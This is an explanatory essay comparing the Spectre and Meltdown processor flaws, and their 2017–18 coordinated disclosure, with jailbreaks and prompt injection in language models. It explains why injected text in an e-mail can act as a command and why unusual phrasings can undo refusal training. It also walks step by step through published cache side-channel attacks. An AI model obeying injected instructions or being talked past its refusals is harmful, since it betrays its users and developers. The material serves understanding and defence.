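# Spectre and Meltdown as a precedent for language model flaws that can be mitigated but not fixed

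## Flaws built into a design, and how such flaws are disclosed

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws in the processors of ordinary computers and phones. Researchers reported them to chip makers in June 2017, and they became public on 3 January 2018. Both arise from speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions it predicts it will need and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. An attacker who can run a program on a machine can use traces of the discarded work to infer data the program has no right to read, such as passwords or another customer's files. Competing chip makers had all adopted speculative execution, so the flaws affected many companies' products. Makers could remove Meltdown from new chips, but they have only made Spectre harder to exploit, and researchers have kept finding ways round the defences.

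Large language models have weaknesses of a similar kind. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text, in a web page or e-mail for example, that a model treats as an instruction from its user. Both weaknesses occur in models from many companies, and developers have so far reduced them without removing the cause. Processor makers faced this situation first. What can the disclosures of 2017 and 2018 teach about flaws inherent in language models?

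### Bugs, class-wide flaws and repairs

Most security flaws are bugs in a single product. For example, a programmer working on a photo app might forget to check that a picture will fit in the memory set aside for it, so that a specially made picture can overwrite the app's own code. The mistake is in a few lines of one program, so the company can correct them and send out an update. The attack then no longer works on updated phones, whatever picture is used.

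A class-wide flaw comes from a shared design, so it appears in many products and many forms at once. Forged e-mail senders are a familiar example. The protocol that mail servers use to pass messages to each other dates from the early 1980s, and its designers included no check that the sender named on a message really sent it. Anyone can put a bank's address in the "From" line, whichever mail program the victim uses. Because the flaw is in the protocol and not in any company's code, no company can fix it alone.

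The two examples also show the difference between a fix and a mitigation. A fix removes the cause, so that no variant of the attack works, as in the corrected photo app. A mitigation makes an attack harder, rarer or less harmful but leaves its cause in place. Mail providers now check whether the owner of an address has authorised the server that sent the message, and they filter out much of what looks suspicious. These measures stop a great deal of forgery, but the protocol still carries forged messages, and a forger can look for an address whose owner never set up the checks. The forgeries that still get through, and the harm they do, are the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after mitigation.

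Single bugs also get mitigations, usually for a few weeks. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, prefers a full fix in nearly all cases but recommends mitigations as a stopgap when a company cannot produce a fix in time. The mitigation may be as simple as telling users to switch off the affected feature. When the flaw is in a basic design, a mitigation may be all that is available, and switching off the feature may be impractical. In January 2018 the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that some chip functions are so central that patching them effectively means turning the computer off.

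### What a processor keeps apart

A computer runs many programs at once and keeps their data in the same memory. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, decides which parts of memory each program may use and records this in tables that ordinary programs cannot change. When a program tries to read an address, the processor checks the tables. If the address belongs to the kernel or to another program, the processor blocks the read and hands control to the kernel, which normally shuts the program down.

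Without isolation between programs, as Schneier pointed out, a malicious advertisement on one website could eavesdrop on a visitor's banking, and an intelligence service could rent space on a cloud computer and spy on all the other customers. The rules of isolation are also exact. For any program and any memory address, engineers know in advance whether the program is allowed to read that address.

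Spectre and Meltdown leak forbidden memory through a side channel rather than an ordinary, permitted read. A side channel is an unintended signal from which an observer can infer a secret, and here the signal is how long a later read takes. Art Manion, who then managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate's commerce committee that these flaws differ from common software vulnerabilities because they are intrinsic to the hardware (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). He said that updates could mitigate some variants but that most would need newly designed chips.

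### How a language model reads its input

A language model is a very large mathematical function, with nothing inside it like the kernel's tables. Software first splits text into tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word, and gives each a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A one-page answer takes several hundred rounds.

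Suppose a developer has told an assistant to keep customer records private, and a user asks it to summarize an e-mail from a stranger. Before the model runs, software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the e-mail into one sequence, usually with special tokens to mark where each begins. The model processes the whole sequence. Developers train it to give the marked parts different weight, and it mostly does, but it has learned this from examples. Prompt injection is possible because no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the e-mail from having the effect of a command, in the way a processor blocks a read.

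Refusals come from training as well. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any kind of document, including a recipe for poison. They then train it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers until it is likely to refuse harmful requests. This tendency is spread over billions of numerical settings, so there is no list of forbidden subjects in the code that a programmer could correct. An odd enough phrasing can make compliance likely again, and developers cannot try every phrasing beforehand. Many companies therefore add mitigations in the form of separate filters that screen what goes into a model and what comes out.

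It is harder to say when a model has a flaw, and when someone has repaired it, than it is for a processor. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that repair may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Its example is a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is useful. The argument only partly applies to jailbreaks, because the paper allowed that some outputs are unacceptable even once, and working instructions for a weapon would surely be among them. Even then, the vendor must judge whether the report describes a lucky phrasing or a method, whereas a processor maker shown a leaked password has no such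 doubt.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can act on it, and publishes once defences are ready. Manion divided the process into five phases: discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, and public awareness.

In the photo app example, a researcher discovers that a certain picture crashes the program and sees that an attacker could take it over. She reports this to the company, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if she needs help reaching the company. To triage the report, an analyst reproduces the crash, judges how serious it is and ranks it against the other reports in the queue. For remediation, programmers write and test a patch, or devise a workaround if no patch is possible yet, and the researcher may confirm that it works. The company and the researcher then publish, so users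 learn of the flaw and the update. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which adapts an international standard, counts deployment as a sixth phase, because a patch only protects users once it is installed.

An embargo is a period in which those who know about a flaw agree to keep it quiet. Embargoes exist because announcing a flaw without a defence helps attackers first. But during an embargo, users remain exposed without knowing it, and anyone else who has found the flaw can use it undisturbed. An embargo therefore relies on the finder having discovered the flaw before criminals did.

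It is hard to apply the condition "once defences are ready" to a class-wide flaw, because mitigations can always be improved, whereas a patch for a photo app is either finished or not. The people involved must therefore decide how much protection is enough before they publish.

### Ninety days

Someone must also decide when the embargo ends. For over a decade Google's researchers left that to the vendor, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' products, cited that experience as its reason for setting a 90-day deadline, after which it published the flaw whether or not the vendor had fixed it. By July 2025 the team had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. It also reported that one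 vendor had become 40% faster at responding over seven years. These are the team's own figures, about vendors who knew that Google was watching, but they are good evidence that companies can meet a deadline when the remedy is a patch.

An obvious objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero answered that its reports usually cover one flaw in a chain, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could have found another way in. That answer depends on attacks being hard to build, and they have become much easier. In November 2026, Silvanovich announced new rules for the team in *Policy and Disclosure* because language models had sped up both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that she considered it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume they do so with no delay.

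Under the old rules, a vendor who patched a flaw in time got a further 30 days for users to install the update. Under the new rules, the flaw is published 90 days after it is reported, whether or not it is fixed. This period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The change comes in steps because vendors had warned that a sudden cut could harm users, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich stopped basing the decision to publish on whether a flaw is fixed because her team and the vendors had often argued over it. She expected more arguments as vendors turn to remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program.

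The 90-day deadline is a convention, and it is weakening. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the time open by default, because complex bugs may need longer collaboration. Hardware flaws have strained the convention most. Project Zero had extended a deadline in ten cases by July 2025, and the longest deadline, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown. Silvanovich left open the possibility of such exceptions.

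### One vendor or many

Disclosure works tolerably well when one researcher deals with one company. Manion told the Senate that this two-party case was "largely a solved problem", since both sides can follow established procedures to a result that generally suits them. He said the case with many vendors "remains unsolved" and gave Meltdown and Spectre as the example. His organization, CERT/CC, coordinates such cases, so it benefits if they seem hard, but it also has three decades of experience with them.

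Suppose the photo app's faulty code came from a free library for opening pictures, and forty other apps use it. The library's author must correct it first, and then forty companies must each release a new version. If the author publishes the flaw as soon as the correction is ready, users of the slower apps are in danger, but if everyone waits, the slowest company determines when the flaw is published. Manion called this a vertical supply chain. In a horizontal one, many vendors must each change their own product. The processor flaws had aspects of both, because chip makers and operating system makers had to act together.

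Experienced practitioners disagree about how many people to tell before a flaw is published. Each new participant makes a leak more likely, but anyone left out will be unprepared when the flaw becomes public. Manion favoured telling more people and keeping the embargo short. In tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, citing leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. These positions come from different kinds of work, since a coordinator sees the companies that nobody told, while a team that reports mostly to one vendor at a time sees the problems that sharing causes. Anthropic's newer policy has a clause for patterns that affect many projects at once. It gives no number of days, only the aim of notifying and supporting every maintainer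 before publication, which suggests that there is still no standard timetable for flaws that affect many vendors.

Sometimes it is unclear who should be told about a flaw. The later web edition of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a notice that the group issued about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. If a classifier was trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, an attacker can alter an input so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The inventors of gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not repair anything already in use. The developers who could act were unknown, and outsiders could not easily tell which products contained such a model.

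Someone who finds a flaw in a leading language model usually knows where to report it, because few companies train these models and most of them take reports. Far more businesses build products on the models, and an outsider often cannot tell which model a product uses. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, which no chip maker can do with chips already sold. But customers cannot easily see which version they are using, as Cattell and colleagues noted, and after a change the finder may be unable to reproduce the original problem. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell whether the company has fixed a flaw or only mitigated it.

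## How Meltdown and Spectre leak memory, and which of them could be repaired

Anyone can buy a processor and attack it, so outsiders can check whether its maker has fixed a flaw. Researchers have done this for Meltdown and Spectre, which both leak data through the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip.

### Running ahead, and the traces it leaves

A processor can add two numbers in about one tick of its clock, but it may wait several hundred ticks for a number to arrive from main memory. It uses the wait to work on later instructions, though which instructions come next often depends on the missing number. Suppose a shop's program checks whether a customer's balance covers a purchase, and the balance has not yet arrived from memory. The processor predicts the result from earlier results of the same check, saves a checkpoint of its working values and continues along the predicted path. If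 the prediction was wrong, it restores the checkpoint and takes the other path. The program's results are the same as if the processor had waited.

Transient instructions are instructions that a processor executes but whose results it throws away. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) found that a laptop processor could execute 188 simple transient instructions before it detected a wrong prediction, which is enough to be useful to an attacker.

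Restoring the checkpoint resets the processor's working values but not its cache, which holds copies of recently used data. The processor copies data into the cache in fixed-size chunks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. If a transient instruction reads something from main memory, the line containing it stays in the cache after the processor discards the result.

A program cannot look up what the cache contains, but it can time its own reads. Kocher and colleagues, among others, did this with a technique called Flush+Reload. The attacker picks some memory that the attacker's program is allowed to read, removes it from the cache, lets other code run, and then times how long it takes to read that memory again. A fast read means that the other code accessed it. In the demonstration code that Kocher and colleagues published, a read that takes 80 ticks or fewer counts as coming from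 the cache.

Researchers had known about cache timing for decades. Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995), in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, searched Intel's designs for properties that could undermine secure systems, and warned that the timing of cache reads could carry information between programs. Their paper described the channel through which the 2018 attacks get data out, but not the use of speculative execution to access that data, although people sometimes cite it as an early warning of Meltdown and Spectre.

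The industry had tolerated that channel because it revealed little. An attacker could learn which memory a program had accessed but not what was in it, and developers of encryption software could protect their programs by making them access memory in the same pattern whatever the key. Careful programming of this kind does not protect against Meltdown.

### Meltdown: a read that runs before its permission check

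Programs constantly call the kernel for tasks such as opening a file, and each call makes the processor switch to the kernel's code and back. To keep the switch fast, operating systems used to list the kernel's memory in every program's page tables and mark those entries as reserved for the kernel. On Linux and Apple's computers, these entries covered all the physical memory in the machine, because the kernel has to work on every program's data. Only the mark kept an ordinary program from accessing that memory, and chip makers recommended this arrangement.

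On vulnerable chips, the processor fetched a value and checked the mark in parallel. If the check failed, the processor didn't act on the failure until the read was due to become final, and by then it had already passed the value to later instructions. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) built a three-step attack that exploits this delay in *Meltdown*.

1. The attacker's program tries to read one byte at a kernel address. The processor will reject the read, but for a moment the byte is available to the instructions that follow.
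2. The next instructions use the byte to choose a place in a large array that belongs to the attacker. The array has 256 pages, one for each value a byte can have, and none of them is in the cache. If the secret byte is 84, the instructions read page 84, and a line from that page enters the cache.
3. The processor acts on the failed check and throws away the byte and everything computed from it. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 pages. Page 84 is fast and the rest are slow, so the secret byte was 84.

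A failed read would normally end the program, so the researchers needed ways to keep the attack running. A program can start a copy of itself to do the forbidden read and crash, or register a routine that takes over after an error. It can also use an Intel feature called TSX, which groups memory operations and, if one fails, undoes the whole group without raising an error. The attack was fastest with TSX, reading 503 kilobytes per second with 0.02% of the data wrong. With an error routine, which needs no special processor feature, it read 123 kilobytes per second with 0.03% wrong. At the higher speed, an attacker could copy 8 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops had, in four to five hours. In one test, the researchers read passwords from Firefox's password manager.

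Lipp and colleagues got Meltdown to work on seven Intel machines in the laboratory and two rented in the cloud. They failed on AMD and ARM chips, although a simpler test showed that those chips also ran instructions past an illegal read and left traces in the cache. They could not rule out that the attack failed only because their code was too slow. AMD's chips later proved not to be vulnerable, while some ARM designs and IBM's Power processors proved to be. A chip is therefore vulnerable only if it runs instructions past an illegal read and also passes them the forbidden value.

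### Kernel page-table isolation and its price

Operating system makers could not change chips already sold, so they dealt with Meltdown by changing the page tables, which the processor uses to turn an address into a location in physical memory. In 2017 researchers at Graz University of Technology had proposed a design called KAISER, which keeps the kernel's memory out of the tables in use while an ordinary program runs. They meant it to stop attackers from finding out where in memory the kernel sits, but it also stops Meltdown, because the processor cannot fetch kernel data early without a table entry for its address. Linux adopted the design as kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), and Microsoft and Apple made similar changes to their systems.

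Lipp and colleagues confirmed that their attack leaked nothing from a Linux system with the KAISER patch. They noted that Intel-type processors require a few kilobytes of kernel memory to stay in every program's tables, such as the code that responds when a device needs attention. This memory contains no passwords, but it might hold addresses that reveal the kernel's location. KPTI is unusually complete, but it is a mitigation rather than a fix because the chip still runs the forbidden read early whenever a table entry exists.

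This defence slows programs down because the processor must switch tables each time a program calls the kernel and again when the kernel returns. When the flaws became public, Jonathan Corbet (2018), an editor of the Linux news site LWN, put the slowdown at 5 to 30% in *Notes from the Intelpocalypse*. Later that year, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, timed six tasks on servers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The table gives the approximate slowdown on a standard Linux kernel with all the Meltdown and Spectre defences they tested switched on.

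| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Open 1,000 network connections and send one byte over each | 15% |
| The same, behind the laboratory's own firewall | 21% |
| Write 10 MB to a local disk, one byte at a time | 50% |
| Write the same data to a shared network file system | 33% |
| Process an image in Matlab | 21% |
| Train a small neural network to read handwritten digits | 16% |

The network and disk tests call the kernel as often as possible, and Prout and colleagues chose them as worst cases. The image and neural network tests hardly call the kernel at all, but they also ran much slower. The team traced this to an update of the processor's microcode, the built-in software that chip makers can change after sale. With every software defence off, the update alone slowed the image test by 19% and the neural network test by 15%. The update was meant to support defences against Spectre variant 2,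 so much of the slowdown in those two tests had little to do with Meltdown.

Well-written programs call the kernel less often, and processors that label their stored table entries don't have to discard them at every switch. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) reported that this labelling had reduced the slowdown from KPTI to almost nothing in real-world use. The measurements at MIT are consistent with this because the laboratory runs a lot of hastily written research code, which KPTI still slows.

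### The repair in new chips, and what got past it

*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) identifies the chips vulnerable to the original Meltdown attack as those that do not enforce the kernel-only mark during transient execution. A fix therefore has to enforce the mark from the start, so that no later instruction receives the forbidden value. Lipp and colleagues had considered stopping the processor from running ahead at all, which would ruin performance, and making every read wait for its permission check, which would slow every read. They preferred to reserve half of all addresses for the kernel, so that the processor could check from the address alone whether a program was allowed to use it.

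In 2018 Intel announced chips with a built-in defence against Meltdown, and it included them in its ninth generation of desktop processors. The original attack does not work on these chips. They report to the operating system that they resist Meltdown, so it leaves KPTI off by default and avoids the slowdown KPTI causes. AMD was already selling fast processors without the flaw, so speed did not depend on it.

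Two more flaws showed how narrow Intel's repair was. Researchers disclosed the first, L1 terminal fault (L1TF), also known as Foreshadow, in August 2018. Besides the kernel-only mark, each table entry has a mark that shows whether the memory it describes is present. A read through an absent entry should stop at once, but Intel's chips briefly continued, using the address still in the entry to fetch any data that the innermost level of the cache held for it. KPTI relies on programs being unable to reach memory that their tables do not list, and L1TF let them read some of it. It could leak data between customers' virtual machines on one cloud server, and from the sealed areas that Intel had built to keep secrets even from the operating system.

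The other flaw, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), is a family of leaks that became public in May 2019. Minkin and colleagues found one of them, Fallout, in the queue where a processor holds values on their way to memory. If a program writes a value and soon afterwards reads it back, the processor supplies it from the queue. To save time, the chip first compares only part of the read's address with the address of the queued write. When a read was going to fail and its address partly matched, Intel's chips supplied the queued value regardless of who had written it. An attacker could therefore make a deliberately faulty read outside the kernel's memory and receive something the kernel had just written. Intel's repair did not stop Fallout because it protected reads of kernel addresses, which the attacker never makes.

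Minkin and colleagues tested whether owners of the repaired chips could safely switch off the software defences, and found that they could not. Every Intel generation they tested leaked, and the ninth was more vulnerable than the older ones, possibly because of its new hardware defences.

Whether Meltdown has been fixed depends on what counts as its cause. Intel fixed the late check of the kernel-only mark. But L1TF and MDS came from a broader behavior in Intel's designs, which let a read that would later be cancelled pass data on, and Intel had to remove that behavior from one part of the chip after another. In 2023 Moghimi disclosed another leak of this type, Downfall, in Intel's sixth to eleventh generations. Fast processors do not seem to need this behavior. AMD, ARM and IBM told Minkin and colleagues that Fallout did not affect their chips, though these are the companies' own findings.

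### Spectre variant 1: recovering one byte

In a Spectre attack, the attacker gets another program, the victim, to read its own memory in the wrong place during speculative execution, so the attack needs no forbidden read. Programs are full of checks that an item number is within range, and variant 1 exploits the processor's predictions of their results. The following two lines, simplified from the demonstration by Kocher and colleagues, are an example of victim code.

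```
if (x < list_length)
    y = table[list[x] * 512];
```

Someone outside the victim supplies the number x. The first line checks that x is a valid position in a list of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15. The second line takes the entry at that position, multiplies it by 512 and reads a large table at the resulting position. As written, the code is correct, because it never reads past the end of the list, whatever x is.

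The secret in the demonstration is a sentence that begins with "The", stored elsewhere in the same program. Computers store a capital T as the number 84. Suppose the T is 1,000 bytes after the start of the list. The attack recovers it as follows.

1. The attacker clears the table and the value of `list_length` from the cache.
2. The attacker calls the code five times with valid positions. The check succeeds each time, so the processor comes to predict success.
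3. The attacker calls the code with x = 1,000. The processor needs `list_length` for the check and has to fetch it from main memory. In the meantime it predicts success and runs the second line.
4. Position 1,000 of the "list" is really the T, so the processor reads 84. It multiplies 84 by 512 and loads place 43,008 of the table into the cache.
5. The value of `list_length` arrives. It is 16, so the prediction was wrong, and the processor discards y. The line from the table remains in the cache.
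6. The attacker times reads at places 0, 512, 1,024 and so on, up to 255 times 512. Place 43,008 is fast, and 43,008 divided by 512 is 84, so the secret byte is a T.

The multiplication keeps the 256 possible answers in separate cache lines. If they were adjacent, one line would hold dozens of them, and the attacker could not tell which one the victim had read. Timings are noisy, so the program repeats the procedure until one answer is clearly ahead. It then moves on to x = 1,001 and finds the "h".

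This unoptimised code read about 10 kilobytes per second on an Intel laptop, roughly a fiftieth of the best rate for Meltdown. The victim and the attacker are parts of one program, as they are in every web browser, where a website's script runs inside the browser's own program. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script that read private memory from the Chrome process it ran in. Chrome's developers had made its clock imprecise to prevent timing attacks, so the researchers had a second thread count continuously and used the count as a clock.

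### Spectre variant 2: a misdirected jump

Programs often jump from one piece of code to another. In an indirect branch, the program looks up the destination of the jump while it runs, as when a media player picks a different routine for each file format. If the destination has to come from main memory, the processor predicts it using the branch target buffer, a small table of recent destinations.

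On the Intel chips that Kocher and colleagues examined, the prediction used only part of the addresses involved and did not depend on which program had made the earlier jumps. An attacker's program on the same core could therefore make a series of jumps that resembled the victim's but all led to an address the attacker chose. When the victim reached its own indirect branch, the processor briefly ran the victim's code at that address.

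The attacker cannot insert new code into the victim, so the code at that address must already be useful to the attacker. Researchers call such code a gadget. It reads memory at an address that the attacker can influence, then uses the result to choose the location of another read, which leaves a trace in the cache, as in variant 1. Gadgets are easy to find, because even a simple Windows program loads several megabytes of shared system code. The researchers wrote a small victim program that combined a secret key with the contents of a file, and found a two-instruction gadget in a standard Windows library. They used it to read the victim's memory, although the victim contained no exploitable mistake. Corbet noted that an attacker who rented a virtual machine could use variant 2 to read data from the cloud provider's host system.

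Kocher and colleagues confirmed that Spectre worked on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen chips and on several Samsung and Qualcomm phone processors built to ARM's design. Because Spectre affected all of these companies' chips, none of them could present it as a rival's mistake, as AMD could with Meltdown.

### Why Spectre had no equivalent repair

Intel repaired Meltdown by enforcing a rule that the chip already had, but Spectre breaks no such rule. When the processor in the worked example reads the T, the victim program is reading its own memory, which the tables allow. Only the programmer's check puts position 1,000 out of bounds, and the processor treats that check as an ordinary comparison because nothing marks it as important to security. Kocher and colleagues noted that Spectre would still work on a processor that prevented ordinary programs from accessing kernel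 memory even speculatively.

Intel (2018) argued that a chip's susceptibility to Meltdown or Spectre does not imply that it works outside its intended specification. For Meltdown this sounds like an excuse, because the kernel-only mark is meant to keep data from ordinary programs. For Spectre it is a fair description, because a processor's specification guaranteed correct results but did not mention what discarded work might reveal. Kocher and colleagues also saw this gap and concluded that a lasting solution would need new specifications stating which information a processor may and may not leak.

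Stopping speculative execution in hardware would remove the cause but make processors much slower. Another idea is to keep transient instructions from changing the cache. Kocher and colleagues thought this would fall short because the wrong path leaves other traces. For instance, it may occupy the processor's multiplication unit and delay a later calculation by an amount that depends on the secret. They had not built attacks of that kind, but they thought virtually any observable effect could be used to leak the secret.

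The remaining option is to repair the software. A programmer can place a special instruction after a risky check, so that the processor waits for the result before it goes on, but it is hard to know which checks need one. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, could add the instruction after every check, but Kocher and colleagues expected that to slow programs severely. Adding it only in code that handles secrets is not enough, because an attacker can use any check in the same program. Old programs would need rebuilding, and some of their makers no longer exist. Corbet expected Linux kernel developers to correct the vulnerable patterns they found and to introduce new ones regularly. The corrections slow programs very little. Prout and colleagues did not measure those in Linux because they expected the effect to be too small.

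Variant 2 is closer to Meltdown in this respect, since a chip could in principle keep one program's jumps from influencing another's predictions, but operating systems had no way to do this on the chips of 2018. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) had reported that recent Intel processors had no effective way to clear the branch predictor. Intel first addressed the problem with the microcode update that slowed the MIT tests, and Linux developers rewrote indirect branches to avoid the predictor. In March 2018 Intel announced redesigned chips with protection against Meltdown and variant 2, leaving variant 1 to software.

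CERT/CC initially wrote in its note, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware." VentureBeat's *only way to fix meltdown and spectre vulnerabilities is to replace cpu* (2018) and Business Insider's *The US Government brutally laid out the magnitude of the Intel processor vulnerabilities* both quoted the sentence, so CERT/CC did advise people to replace their processors. In the sentence before it, one article has CERT/CC blaming choices in the processors' architecture and the other has it blaming choices in their implementation, which suggests that the group was still revising the note. CERT/CC dropped the advice a day later but kept updating the note, *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), until 2022. Owners could not have followed the advice anyway. Intel's redesigned chips were months away, and because Spectre affected every major maker,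 nobody sold a comparable processor without it.

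## The 2017 embargo and its early end

Intel, AMD and Arm had known about both flaws for seven months when CERT/CC wrote its note. They had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, once they and their customers had defences ready, but published on 3 January because outsiders had worked out part of the secret.

### One discovery by several teams

Jann Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, reported the flaws to the three companies on 1 June 2017. Horn (2018) named ten other researchers who had reported them. The work came from Google, three universities (Graz, Pennsylvania and Adelaide) and the companies Cyberus Technology and Rambus, according to SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*.

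Several teams found the flaws independently, which is less of a coincidence than it looks. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports on a panel held in Sydney three weeks after the flaws became public. The hardware designer Andrew Huang said there that researchers already knew about both speculative execution and timing side channels. Benno Rice, a developer of the free operating system FreeBSD, added that combining them was new.

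Since several teams had found the flaws, attackers might have found them too. Intel saw no sign that anyone had misused them. But Sri Sridharan of the Florida Center for Cybersecurity pointed out in MeriTalk (2018) that defenders had no way to track whether anyone had used the flaws, so Intel's finding is weak reassurance.

### A circle that grew slowly

Under its usual rule, Project Zero would have published at the end of August, 90 days after the report. After consulting the companies, it extended the deadline to 9 January, 222 days after the report and the day of Microsoft's monthly update. The companies later told Congress that the flaws and their mitigations were too complex for the normal 90-day period, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

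The chip makers decided whom else to tell. Project Zero treats Google like any other vendor, so it did not warn Google's security staff and expected Intel to do so, according to SC Magazine (2018). The chip makers, however, assumed that Horn had already told his colleagues. Google's incident response team therefore heard about the flaws in mid-July, 45 days late, as its engineer Matt Linton recalled in SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018).

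The table shows when various groups learned of the flaws. It combines the accounts in SearchSecurity and Edge with a timeline by Thomas Gleixner, one of the maintainers of Linux for x86 (Intel and AMD) processors. Gleixner (2019), in *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, puts the report to Intel in July, but Horn and Intel both date it to June.

| When | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
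| Mid-July | Google's incident response team |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other suppliers of Linux, according to Gleixner |
| October | The x86 maintainers of Linux, who heard part of the story about Meltdown |
| End of November | Red Hat, officially, according to its own security manager |
| 21 December | The x86 maintainers, who now heard about Spectre |
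| Around Christmas | FreeBSD |
| 3 January 2018 | CERT/CC, the US Department of Homeland Security, smaller cloud companies and the public |

Keeping the group small also meant that nobody in it saw the whole problem. Web browsers are an obvious target for Spectre, yet the companies did not include them in the work until late October, after Microsoft told the others that it had written a working browser attack. By then, nearly five of the embargo's seven months had passed.

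### Linux developers kept apart

Developers around the world maintain Linux together, mostly on public mailing lists. Companies such as Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical, and volunteer projects such as Debian, package it for users. For an ordinary software flaw, the Linux security team can call in anyone it needs, and it usually keeps the flaw secret for 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

The Linux team had no such freedom with a hardware flaw, because the companies that knew about it set the terms. Gleixner summed up their message in August 2017 as "Don't worry about Linux, we are taking care of that". By his account, Intel told Red Hat, SUSE and other suppliers about the flaw in September, but did not let them talk to each other and assigned a separate team to each.

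Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, gave a similar account at a conference in Vancouver, according to an eWeek report relayed in Slashdot's *Intel Blocked Collaboration On Spectre/Meltdown Fixes, Says Linux Kernel Developer*. He said the Linux companies would normally have worked on one solution, but they were kept apart and each produced a different one. Intel never told Oracle, which also supplies a version of Linux. Kernel developers "yelled" and pleaded, he said, and Intel finally let them talk to each other in the last week of December.

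Employees of Linux companies were at least told about the flaws during the embargo, but much of the kernel's code gets its final review from other developers, who are responsible for Linux as a whole. Lutomirski (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, a thread on a kernel mailing list, estimated that five or fewer of these developers outside Intel were told in good time. Those few had no channel for talking to the people preparing the same patches at Red Hat or SUSE.

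Intel's arrangement was an extreme form of the hub-and-spoke model that is normal in simple cases, where the party that holds the information talks to each affected company separately. Microsoft told Congress that a case like Meltdown and Spectre can require a "shared-bus" model, in which the companies also talk directly to each other. Carnegie Mellon University's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), a set of slides by CERT/CC, suggested the shared-bus model as a possible better solution and quoted Microsoft's answer.

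In early November 2017, chip makers, researchers and a few vendors such as Google and Microsoft met face to face. Their lawyers first had to agree on terms that kept proprietary information out of the discussion. A Google engineer explained to competitors how to rewrite programs to avoid Spectre variant 2. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response, called the meeting a turning point. "Up until then, we were all afraid to talk to one another," Linton said.

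The x86 maintainers of Linux did not learn about Spectre until 21 December, 19 days before the planned publication date and 13 days before the actual one, with Christmas in between. Even if the embargo had lasted as long as planned, they would have known about the flaw for less than a tenth of it.

### How outsiders worked it out

Meltdown was easier to work on because Linux developers could discuss the patches in public without mentioning it. The patches used page-table isolation, which the Graz researchers had designed for a different purpose, to hide the kernel's location from attackers. Kees Cook, a kernel security engineer at Google who knew about Meltdown, helped to bring in the maintainers around the end of October. In his view, the work went faster from then on.

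The patches slowed Linux down, and their stated security benefit was too modest to explain the effort behind them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, usually resists patches that make it slower, but he did not resist these. Cook described what observers concluded: "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong".

Anyone who followed the Linux mailing lists could see the work speeding up. On 4 December Gleixner (2017), in *x86/kpti*, posted a major overhaul of the design in 60 patches. By 20 December the series had reached version 163, and LWN wrote that it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". An equivalent set for ARM processors was in progress. On 30 December Corbet (2017), in *Kernel page-table isolation merged*, reported that Torvalds had accepted a fundamental change "quite late in the development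 cycle".

There were clues outside Linux too. In November, Alex Ionescu, an expert on operating systems, spotted Microsoft's version of the defence in test releases of Windows. Two competing operating systems were making the same change at the same time, even though it slowed them down, which pointed to a problem in the hardware. Corbet wrote on 4 January that rumours of an undisclosed processor flaw had been circulating since before LWN first covered the patches in November.

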